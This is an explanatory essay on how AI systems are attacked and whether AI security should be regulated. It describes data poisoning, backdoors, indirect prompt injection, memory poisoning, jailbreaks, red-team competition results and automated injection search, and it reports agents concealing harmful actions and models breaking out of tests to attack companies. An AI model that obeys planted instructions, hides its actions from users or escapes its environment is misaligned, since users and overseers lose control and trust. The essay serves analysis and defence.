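# How attackers manipulate advanced AI systems, and the case for regulating AI security

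## What it means to manipulate an AI system

Manipulating an AI system means deliberately changing something it depends on (its training data, the software around it or the text it is given) so that it serves the attacker rather than its owner or user. Researchers have studied such attacks since at least the mid-2000s, when the targets were programs that detected spam and computer worms. The subject became a public policy issue once companies began connecting language models to email accounts and company files, because a manipulated model with that access can take harmful actions as well as give wrong answers. Preventing such manipulation is called AI security. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), which extends a document from Japan's AI Safety Institute, treats AI security as the part of AI safety concerned with malicious actions against a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability (that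 is, leaks, tampering and outages). Critics argue that AI is spreading without security rules, that manipulation will become more common and more harmful as a result, and that governments should step in.

### The parts of an AI assistant

Suppose a small architecture firm installs an assistant that reads the staff's email, searches the shared folders, drafts replies and can send files. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusted during training to make the predictions fit a very large body of text, the training data. Further training on example conversations taught the model to follow instructions, and to refuse some of them.

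The weights normally stay fixed while the assistant works, but the context changes from task to task. The context is all the input the model uses to produce an answer. If an architect asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the context holds the firm's standing instructions (the system prompt), the architect's request, and the emails themselves.

A model on its own only produces text. Ordinary software around it turns some of that text into action. When the model outputs a command to send a file, for example, the software sends the file, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This loop makes the assistant an AI agent.

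### Five points of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attackers partly by what they control. For systems like the firm's assistant, it lists the training data, the model's weights, the documents and web pages the model reads, and the queries it receives. Attackers can also target the conventional software around the model, most of which the taxonomy leaves to ordinary cybersecurity.

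An attacker can corrupt a model's training data without access to the developer's systems. Developers collect text from the web, and some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so someone who buys the lapsed domains on such a list can replace what developers download. The attacker may want to plant a backdoor, so that an assistant behaves normally until it reads an email containing a certain phrase, and then misbehaves. Such data poisoning lasts as long as the model does and affects every product built on it. *The Cybersecurity Crisis of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that data poisoning particularly appeals to attackers because one effort can compromise several models for an extended time.

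Changing the stored weights achieves a similar result more directly. The attacker may break into the system where the firm or its supplier stores the model, or publish a doctored model and wait for people to download it. The change lasts until someone replaces the file. Further training by the new owner does not reliably remove it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning (extra training for a particular use) and additional safety training.

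The surrounding software includes the connector to the mail server, the plug-ins, the code libraries and the passwords that let the assistant into the shared folders. An intruder who alters the mail connector can copy every attachment without influencing the model. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack if the intruder got in by tampering with a component that many firms install. The change persists until someone finds and removes it, and a stolen password works until the firm cancels it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that this route deserves more attention than it gets, because most published attacks on models rely on mathematical calculations that practical attackers may never perform, while ordinary intruders can reach the same goals. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a Department for Science,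 Innovation and Technology assessment for the British government, classes a weakness as a software flaw if it would remain without the AI, and as specific to AI if it exists only because the AI does.

Anyone who knows an employee's email address can add to the text that the assistant reads. David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker changes only the context, so the influence normally ends with the task. However, it returns whenever the assistant opens the same document, and nobody can recall a file the assistant has already sent. The influence can last longer in assistants that keep notes between conversations. A planted email may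 lead such an assistant to record something false, such as that an outside address belongs to the firm's accountant, and the entry will shape later conversations until someone deletes it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists this attack, known as memory poisoning, among those that the autonomy of agents makes possible. It happens while the system is in use, not during training.

Lastly, the user may be the attacker. An employee might word a request to get the model to write the kind of fraudulent letter its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak like this changes the model's behavior only in that conversation, but the wording can spread, and other people can use it until the developer responds.

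The attacks that last longest are generally harder to direct at a chosen target. To alter a model's weights, an attacker needs access to a supplier or has to get a victim to install the wrong file. An attacker who poisons web pages can't be sure that any developer will collect them as training data. A hostile email reaches its target directly and costs almost nothing to send, so the most exposed part of an assistant's design is how it handles what it reads.

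### Why instructions and data run together

Programmers have largely solved a version of this problem in older software. Many websites store their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a programmer carelessly inserts a visitor's text into a command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the meaning of the command and treats the text as a value, whatever it contains. Processors offer similar protection by marking regions of memory as non-executable, so that data stored there cannot run as code.

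A language model has no equivalent. The system prompt, the architect's request and a stranger's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens, which it uses to predict what comes next. Developers insert labels to mark where the user's words and outside material begin, and they train models to give some labels priority over others. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence, and following them is a learned tendency. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes the ranking as "not an architectural guarantee".

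Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, gave the missing property a definition. Take a task *s*, some data *d*, and a short probe *x* that could itself serve as an instruction. Run the model *g* once with the probe among the data and once with the probe among the instructions, and measure how much the two distributions of outputs differ:

$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}\,\big[\,D\big(g(s,\;x+d),\;g(s+x,\;d)\big)\,\big]$$

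Here *D* is a measure of difference, and the average runs over many choices of *s*, *d* and *x*. A model that just joins its two inputs end to end receives the string *s*, *x*, *d* in both cases, so its score is zero. A model that never followed instructions in the data would usually score high.

To estimate this, Zverev and colleagues used probes whose answers are easy to spot in a model's output. One task asked for the sentiment of a passage about a disappointing product launch, and the passage ended with a request for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" appeared in the output, the model had obeyed the passage instead of analysing it. Of the probes that a model answered when they were placed in the instructions, the share it ignored when they were placed in the data ranged from 13 to 73 percent across nine models. Fine-tuning raised the average for the seven open models to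 about 95 percent, but the share of probes in the instructions that they answered fell from 68 to 50 percent. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score from 21 to 95 percent with no loss of usefulness, though GPT-4 had also helped to generate the test, and it still obeyed hundreds of probes that it should have ignored. All of these models are long out of date, so the definition is now more useful than the scores.

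More recently, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggested that role labels are unreliable because the style of a text can outweigh its label. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigned to each token. They trained the classifiers on identical web text wrapped in different labels, so that only the labels distinguished one role from another. They then tested an open model, gpt-oss-20b, on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85 percent probability under the correct labels, 83 percent with the labels removed, and 85 percent when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words. In other models too, text that read like a user's request registered mostly as a user's request, even when it was labelled as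 material from a tool.

Researchers disagree about how permanent the weakness is. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the architecture so that the system rotates the list of numbers representing each data token before processing begins. The same word then has a different representation as data than as an instruction. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection, and recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that outsiders can trick into using its privileges for them. On that view, the designer should limit what the model can do.

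No architecture by itself removes the difficulty that the same text can be both data and instruction. A database never needs to treat a customer's surname as a command, but an architect may well tell the assistant to do whatever the project manager's latest email asks. The system must then track who has authority over what, as well as where each token came from.

### Adversarial examples

An older form of manipulation involves no instructions. An image classifier assigns a label to a picture, and an attacker who has its weights can calculate which small changes to the pixels will most raise the score of a wrong label. The resulting image, called an adversarial example, may look unchanged to a person. Vassilev and colleagues describe cases where classifiers mistook altered images of stop signs for speed limit signs, and where people wearing glasses were misidentified in high-security settings.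 The error lasts only as long as the altered image or object stays in view. They also point out that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proof that cryptographers demand, so designers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

### Manipulated AI, AI as a tool, and accidents

People often use the term "AI attack" for situations that have different causes. If a stranger's email gets a firm's AI assistant to send out confidential drawings, the stranger has manipulated an AI. If a fraudster has a chatbot write an email that deceives an employee, the fraudster has manipulated the employee, using the AI as a tool. Jailbreaks belong to both categories because the user manipulates the model to use it as a tool. Vassilev and colleagues put this kind of misuse under its own heading.

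An AI can also do harm without an attacker. Zverev and colleagues describe a simulated email program, running on a small Microsoft model, that was instructed to summarise messages and ignore any requests inside them. When a co-worker planning a team event asked for a quick confirmation, the program sent one. The co-worker meant no harm and was writing to a person, but a hostile sender could exploit the same flaw. Other cases do not resemble prompt injection. For example, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) cites an August 2026 Reuters report that a Meta model hacked another company during testing.

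*Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a European Union training module, defines cybersecurity as protection against deliberate interference, which excludes accidents. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction. A rise in AI-written fraud is not evidence that people are manipulating AI systems more often, and a rule that prevents accidents, fraud or manipulation may do nothing about the other two.

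### The critics' argument in three premises

*The Cybersecurity Crisis of Artificial Intelligence* warned of "unrestrained adoption" in 2023, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's assessment found in May 2024 that rapid adoption was creating risks that traditional security practice might not address. The case for regulation that grew out of such warnings rests on three premises: the attacks work, unregulated growth increases the harm they do, and regulation would reduce that harm.

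Experiments can partly show whether the attacks work, provided that they use current models and let the attacker adapt to the defence. But attackers may not bother to carry out an attack that works in an experiment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* reports an extensive academic literature but relatively few documented incidents in operation, and says that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and supply-chain compromise because these are cheaper and more reliable. Supporting the premise therefore also requires records of real breaches, detailed enough to show whether manipulation of the AI caused them.

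A rising count of incidents is not enough to support the claim about growth, because twice as many assistants would produce about twice as many incidents even if each one stayed as safe. The critics need figures on how many systems are in use, how much access they have and how often attacks on them succeed. They also need some reason to think that the absence of rules, and not growth in use alone, accounts for the damage.

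Rules would help only if they changed what companies do and those changes prevented harm. Testing this calls for comparing the same companies before and after a rule took effect, or similar companies under different rules. David C's short history of SQL injection shows why the claim needs evidence of its own. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites but few had dealt with the risk. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build AI into most applications, but attributes the eventual decline in SQL injection to better defaults and methods prompted by a decade of breaches, and does not credit regulation. Advocates of rules for AI have to show that, without them, the same improvement would come later or not at all.

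## The argument that unregulated growth makes manipulation worse

The critics expect the harm from manipulated AI systems to grow faster than the number of systems in use, and they think that the companies able to prevent it have too little reason to do so. The yearly harm *H* is roughly a product:

$$H = N \times p \times L$$

Here *N* is the number of systems in use, *p* is the chance that someone manipulates a given system during the year, and *L* is the average loss when that happens. If all three doubled, harm would rise eightfold. The argument gives technical reasons to expect *L* to rise and *p* to stay high, and economic reasons why developers might not lower *p* on their own.

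### The technical argument

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who teaches public policy at Harvard, defends both parts. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), he and Barath Raghavan trace the weakness to the lack of separation between instructions and data. They argue that an agent has to read material that outsiders control to be useful, so its main selling point also exposes it to attack. They think a designer can have only two of speed, intelligence and security. An agent that works quickly on hard tasks has no time to verify what it reads, one that verifies everything is slow, and one that is both quick and secure can do only a few things.

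In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, from January 2026, the same two writers call prompt injection unsolvable, but they concede that nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way developers train them. The concession is easier to defend than the claim that the problem is unsolvable. The critics can accept it, because their argument only requires the weakness to last through the years when companies are connecting agents to their accounts and files.

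The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, explained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The architecture firm's assistant meets all three conditions, so an instruction planted in one email could make it find a confidential drawing and email it out. There would be little to steal if the assistant couldn't open the shared folders, and the attacker would have no easy way in if it didn't read strangers' email. The drawing would stay inside the firm if the assistant couldn't send email or use a substitute, such as loading an image from a web address that contains the stolen text.

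By June 2025 Willison could list 17 cases of this flaw in commercial products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But a vendor can only fix the combinations it sells. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models, encourages users to assemble their own. Someone might install one tool that reads a private database, another that browses the web and another that posts messages. Each tool may be safe alone, but no company has reviewed the combination. A rule that certified products one at a time would miss this danger. The trifecta also covers only data theft, but an agent that can delete records or make payments can do damage without sending any data out.

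Users and companies have been willing to grant broad access. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read email, manage calendars and run commands on its owner's computer. It became popular in late January 2026 and by March had more than 260,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars work much like bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use. Choi's *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) cites a survey in which 74 percent of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary.

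Connected agents can also infect one another. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack into seven stages, starting with prompt injection. The attacker may then get the model to ignore its safety training, find out what it can access, store the instructions in its memory, feed it new commands from the internet, spread to other systems, and finally steal or destroy something. In one experiment the paper describes, instructions hidden in an email made an assistant copy them, along with private data, into messages it drafted later, and these messages infected the recipients' assistants. An attacker can therefore gain more by breaking into an agent with more connections. Like David C, Schneier and colleagues doubt that developers can fix prompt injection in current models, so they advise designers to block the later stages.

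Shared components add a different kind of risk. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one flaw can spread through all of them. Even models from different developers may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

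If 1,000 firms each face a 1 percent chance of compromise this year, the expected number of victims is ten, whether or not they share a model. If their weaknesses are unrelated, there will almost certainly be fewer than 30 victims. If every compromise depends on the same flaw, there is a 99 percent chance of no victims and a 1 percent chance of 1,000. Attackers will also work harder to find a shared flaw, since they could use it to compromise every firm. An advantage of sharing is that one correction by the developer can protect every firm, though Bengio and colleagues warn that repairs after deployment disrupt the businesses that depend on the model.

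Not all of these writers draw a political conclusion. Willison advises users to avoid the dangerous combination, and Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. If the technical argument is right, securing agents requires continuing effort and giving up some useful features. Whether companies will do this without a legal duty depends on their incentives.

### The economic argument

Schneier made the economic case about ordinary software long before companies sold AI agents. In *Sue Companies, Not Coders* he called computer security an economic problem, and in *Information Security and Externalities* he argued that companies find it cheaper to put up with occasional bad press and fix flaws later than to design security in from the start. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and AI agents can impose such costs on people who never chose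 the product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that acts on a poisoned document, where the loss falls on whoever was dealing with the agent's owner.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer could spend 3 million dollars a year on security to cut the yearly chance of a 100 million dollar loss from 10 percent to 4 percent. The expected loss would fall from 10 million to 4 million, so society would save 6 million by spending 3 million. But if the developer bears only 20 percent of losses, and its customers and their clients bear the rest, its own expected loss would fall by just 1.2 million. The developer would decline because the spending would leave it 1.8 million worse off.

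The developer would break even if it bore half of the losses, so a law could change its decision without making it pay for all of them. The example also assumes that the spending works. If the same 3 million lowered the chance only to 8 percent, society would save 2 million, and a rule requiring the spending would waste 1 million a year.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts similar reasoning in general form. A company keeps adding checks on its agents until the last one costs as much as it saves the company. In simplified notation, it stops where

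$$\kappa'(v)=\theta\,B'(v)$$

Here *v* is the amount of checking, *κ′* is the cost of a little more checking, *B′* is the benefit to everyone of that extra checking, and *θ* is the share of that benefit the company captures. Society would be best served if the company acted as though *θ* were 1. Each additional check costs more than the last, so a company with a lower *θ* stops too early. One reason for a low *θ* is that a company's checking also produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other companies can use for free.

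Buyers might pay for security if they could recognise it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares their position with George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average quality falls. Similarly, a developer can't charge more for a secure assistant if it looks just like an insecure one. Audits and certificates help if they are hard to fake. They do less for outsiders, who have no say in which product a company buys, so the same work argues that large externalities call for liability as well as disclosure.

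Competition can make matters worse. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer who delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and that governments may hesitate to slow their own industries if they think other countries will not do the same.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) only partly supports this argument. In its formal model, one AI model provider sells to several competing firms. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety and bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms then make their own safety investments and compete for customers, and only they pay for accidents. The provider may invest too little, because a safer AI model benefits every firm but the fees return only part of that benefit. Competition among the firms, however, increases their safety spending, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs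 and can take business from its rivals. Each firm therefore invests more than would maximise the industry's total profit.

Tsoy also works out when the firms' investment exceeds the level that is best for profits and consumers' gains from trade combined. With *m* firms, whose products have similarity *γ* on a scale from 0 to 1, this happens if

$$\gamma^2(m-1)+\gamma>2$$

Two firms can never meet the condition, but five firms do once *γ* exceeds about 0.6. Competition therefore leads to underspending only under some conditions, and who pays for accidents matters a lot. The result is limited because its measure of welfare omits the harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy also assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as developers add safety training data, which may not hold when an attacker changes tactics.

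Choi asks how widely a firm will deploy AI if more capable systems come with more access. The firm chooses its level of deployment *α* and its security spending *d* to maximise

$$\pi=(\theta+\mu)\alpha-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+d}\,\lambda\alpha\theta-d$$

In this formula *θ* stands for the AI's capability, *μ* for the firm's readiness to use it, and *λ* for the severity of a breach. The fraction *α*/(*α*+*d*) is the chance of a breach. If *λθ* is greater than 1 and deployment is worthwhile at all, the best choice is

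$$\alpha^*=\theta+\mu+1-2\sqrt{\lambda\theta}$$

As long as *λ* is larger than *θ*, better AI makes the firm deploy less, because the added danger outweighs the added productivity. Choi calls this a deployment paradox, and it suggests that firms facing heavy losses will limit their own use of AI without any law. However, a firm responds only to the losses it bears, so it restrains itself less when more of the harm falls on others. If outsiders bear 80 percent of the losses, the firm acts as though *λ* were a fifth of its true size, so it deploys more and spends less on protecting each unit.

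### The case against new rules

Attacks may become less successful without any law. An interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that developers had improved their training methods and that prompt-injection success rates were declining. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that success rates for attacks on safeguards were still falling, though they remained relatively high. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep improving security, since an agent that leaks its owner's email is hard to sell. Schneier and Raghavan themselves describe models' overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices, which developers could presumably change.

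Willison doubts that partial protection is worth much, and calls a 95 percent detection rate a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That calculation overstates the attacker's chances, because a defender who notices the first few failures can block the sender. Even so, better models reduce total harm only if *p* falls faster than *N* and *L* together grow.

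Customers might also force developers to improve. Large companies can demand tests and contractual guarantees, and Foley & Lardner, a law firm, expects products with serious injection flaws to cause reputational harm that businesses will want to avoid. If an incident in the invented example also cost the developer 30 million in lost business, the developer's private loss would be 50 million, and the security spending would just break even.

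Insurers could have a similar effect by charging careless companies more, but experience with cyber insurance is discouraging. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) recount how the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts in 2012, hoping that insurers would spread good security practice, much as fire insurance encouraged people to install sprinklers. The market for cyber insurance grew, but most insurers ended up basing prices on a company's revenue and industry. They lacked data because many incidents went unreported, attackers kept changing their methods, and insurers could not tell from questionnaires whether a customer had set up its protections properly. They did not expect the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020.

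Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to develop the same way, partly because shared models expose many customers to the same failure. They are reasoning from one market, and cyber insurers did sometimes require specific protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. But the example still matters because insurers mostly did not produce the result that opponents of regulation hope for, despite having years to do so.

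Existing law may already shift some losses onto the companies responsible. When Air Canada refused to honour a discount its chatbot had promised, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for errors in its AI search summaries (Willison, 2026). In *AI and Liability*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) want courts to go further and treat every AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it.

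But neither ruling involved an attacker. If a stranger's email manipulates an assistant, the company that deployed it can blame the stranger, the model's developer or the victim. Jones Walker, another law firm, describes a statute that stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy but still lets them dispute causation, foreseeability and the victim's share of the fault. Foley & Lardner consider it unclear whether failing to test for such attacks would count as negligence, a product defect or a breach of some future law. Schneier replied to an older version of this worry in *On Software Liabilities* by pointing out that courts already divide the blame for car accidents among drivers, vehicles and road design. Courts can probably do the same for AI, but victims will first need evidence of what happened inside the system.

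The objection about timing is harder for the critics to answer. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. Their example is rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer, which such thresholds do not count. A law that required a particular filter against prompt injection could become outdated in the same way, and companies would keep paying for the filter after attackers had learned to evade it.

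Rules can also do economic damage. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never reduce total investment in safety, but strict ones cut profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy contrasts the investment result with a 2025 model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak rules lower safety investment. The two models treat costs and competition differently, so theory alone does not show which result to expect.

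In July 2026, after two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Schneier called attempts to control AI futile and urged governments to concentrate on defence (Schneier on Security, 2026). His essay concerns AI as an attacker, so it is compatible with requiring companies to protect their agents from manipulation.

Some proposals try to avoid making any one method permanent. Schwarcz and Wolff would start with compulsory incident reports, audits and tests, and they accept that regulators will make mistakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares liability with immunity for companies that submit to audits and disclose their practices, and with a scheme that compensates victims without assigning fault. In the invented example, immunity would remove the developer's existing 1.2 million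 incentive, so the audits would have to achieve more than the lawsuits they replaced.

### Observations that would count against each side

The critics' technical claim would look weak if losses per agent fell in places without security rules, even as agents gained more access. Falling success rates on a fixed set of test attacks would be weaker evidence against it, since real attackers adapt. Their economic claim would be weaker if developers already bore most of the losses, if buyers paid more for products that independent testers had found secure, or if insurers cut premiums for companies with verified protections.

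Opponents of regulation would be wrong to trust in better training if losses per agent rose even as models became more robust. Their case for relying on markets and courts would be hard to sustain if companies left cheap, well-known protections unused when outsiders bore the losses, if insurers excluded AI attacks from their policies, or if victims of manipulated agents regularly failed to recover their losses. Their concern that regulation would lock in the wrong methods would be weaker if broadly worded rules kept prompting companies to adopt new defences as attacks changed.

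A low number of reported incidents would not support either side, because attackers may prefer easier methods and, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out, companies have strong reasons not to disclose incidents. Counts are therefore more informative where companies must report incidents than where disclosure is voluntary.

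## Experiments on hidden instructions in what an AI agent reads

In experiments, researchers can record every attempted attack, including the failures, without relying on companies to disclose incidents. Experiments are therefore the most direct evidence for the critics' premise that the attacks work. At least some indirect prompt injection attacks succeeded against even the most resistant models that researchers tested. But success rates range from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, partly because the models differ and partly because the tests gave attackers very different amounts of information, time and help.

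### From planted text to harmful action

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built 41 test scenarios around ordinary work. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a message about a contract deadline and a fake marketing email, where the attacker has planted an instruction to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary.

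When the user makes the request, the attacker's text enters the context with the rest of the mail. If that text makes marking a message as read look like a sensible next step, the model outputs the command. The software runs it with the user's permissions because it cannot trace the command to a particular part of the context. The model then writes a summary that looks complete, and the user misses the deadline.

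As models have improved, attackers have had to change what they write. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that text written to look like an administrator's order often worked on the first attempt against a small open model but largely failed against OpenAI's GPT-5. The texts that worked on GPT-5 built on the user's task, so that the attacker's action seemed to be part of it.

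### The 2026 public competition

Dziemian and colleagues used their scenarios in a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with a prize pool of 40,000 dollars. Two government bodies that test AI models, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), collaborated on the study, as did several developers of the targeted models. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, so the method and the patterns matter more now than the ranking.

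The scenarios covered agents that call tools such as email or banking software, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Participants succeeded most often against the tool-calling agents (4.8 percent of attempts) and least often against the coding agents (2.5 percent).

In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it. A program checked whether the agent had issued the harmful command, and a language model then checked the agent's final answer for signs that anything had gone wrong. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to read only the final answer, and the full log of an agent's actions is usually too long to check.

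The published rates count only attacks in which the agent also concealed the harmful action, so they are lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed the action in only about a quarter of the cases where it took it, so it must have acted for the attacker in around 2 percent of attempts, four times its published rate. Concealment matters a great deal if the user could still undo the damage, but it matters less if, for example, an architecture firm's assistant has already emailed a confidential drawing to a stranger.

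Other features of the design made the attackers' work easier. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which command they had to get the agent to issue. They could also see the agent's response and revise their text before asking for a verdict. Someone emailing a real company would have to guess most of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to a single-step attack. This bound holds only for attackers no more skilled than the participants, and the competition did not test attacks spread over several messages.

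The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. The published rates include every attempt, even exploratory ones. Participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts, and 13 percent of those succeeded, compared with 3 percent of all attempts.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Across all the models, the correlation between capability and attack success was weak enough to be due to chance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws the same conclusion and suggests companies compare models on security before choosing one. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than capability. If so, newer models will not automatically be more secure, and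 security depends on the spending decisions that the economic argument is about.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

A success rate of 0.5 percent may sound reassuring, but an attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 0.5 percent, an attacker who makes 100 tries has about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and it takes 139 tries for that chance to pass 50 percent. If *p* is 8.5 percent, it takes only eight.

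These figures are only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent. Some tasks are much harder to hijack than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and broke it in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had a 0.5 percent chance of success, they would have broken it in about 30. The comparison is loose because they did not spread their attempts evenly, but the gap is large. An attacker who needs one particular action from one particular agent may fail no matter how many emails they send.

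CAISI found a similar pattern when it repeated fixed attacks for *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. It ran attacks aimed at five different harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57 percent on a single run to 80 percent over all 25. If every run had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one run would almost certainly have succeeded on each of the five tasks, but repetition adds little when an attack hardly ever works.

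Attackers also copy attacks that have worked. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found groups of nearly identical texts that succeeded across several models. The largest group presented the conversation to the model as a simulation, and it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant wrote every text in that group. Near-identical attacks tend to succeed or fail together. A developer can defeat every copy by training a model to ignore the template, but until then one person's discovery threatens many systems.

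### Old attacks, new attacks and borrowed attacks

CAISI's 2025 test also showed that a fixed set of attacks can understate how vulnerable an agent is. CAISI tested an agent running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated work environments with email, banking, travel and chat tools, built by researchers at ETH Zurich. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks for practice and keeping the others for the test. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the three environments that the staff had not used for practice.

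The model is long obsolete, so the 81 percent has no bearing on the agents companies use today. But a low success rate for known attacks still shows only that the developer has dealt with those attacks, and an attacker who studies a new model may quickly find others.

Studying a commercial model means sending it many test messages, which costs money and may attract the developer's attention. Hofer and colleagues asked whether an attacker could avoid this by preparing the attack on a small, free model. They used a method that needs access to a model's weights and calculates which tokens to swap to make the model more likely to agree to the attacker's request. It typically produces near-gibberish strings. They prepared such strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, kept the tasks where the strings had worked, and tried those strings on seven other models.

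The strings succeeded between 22 and 36 percent of the time on larger models from the same family. They succeeded less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Searching directly against GPT-5 worked better. Hofer and colleagues had one language model write an injection and revise it based on the target's responses, keeping the most promising versions at each round. This method, which needs no access to the target's weights, succeeded on about 5 percent of tries against GPT-5. Over four runs, it succeeded at least once on 30 percent of the 80 combinations of user task and attacker's goal. Using a stronger model as the attacker also helped. When the researchers searched for a single text that would work across many tasks, the success rate was 4.7 percent with GPT-5 as the attacker and 0.4 percent with the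 smaller GPT-5-mini.

Needing access to the target is therefore a real obstacle for an attacker, but a modest one when anyone can open an account. The competition also suggests that attackers can get around it by developing their attacks on a stronger model. Dziemian and colleagues replayed a sample of successful attacks on every model. None of those taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks transfer much better from strong models to weak ones than the reverse, so a skilled attacker who beats the strongest model can beat many of the others with little extra work.

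### Automated attackers in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, fewer than 1 percent of the competition's attacks succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, took this as a sign that human testing might be nearing its limit, and asked whether developers had solved the problem. But the figure comes from replaying stored attacks, so it cannot rule out that people could invent new ones that work.

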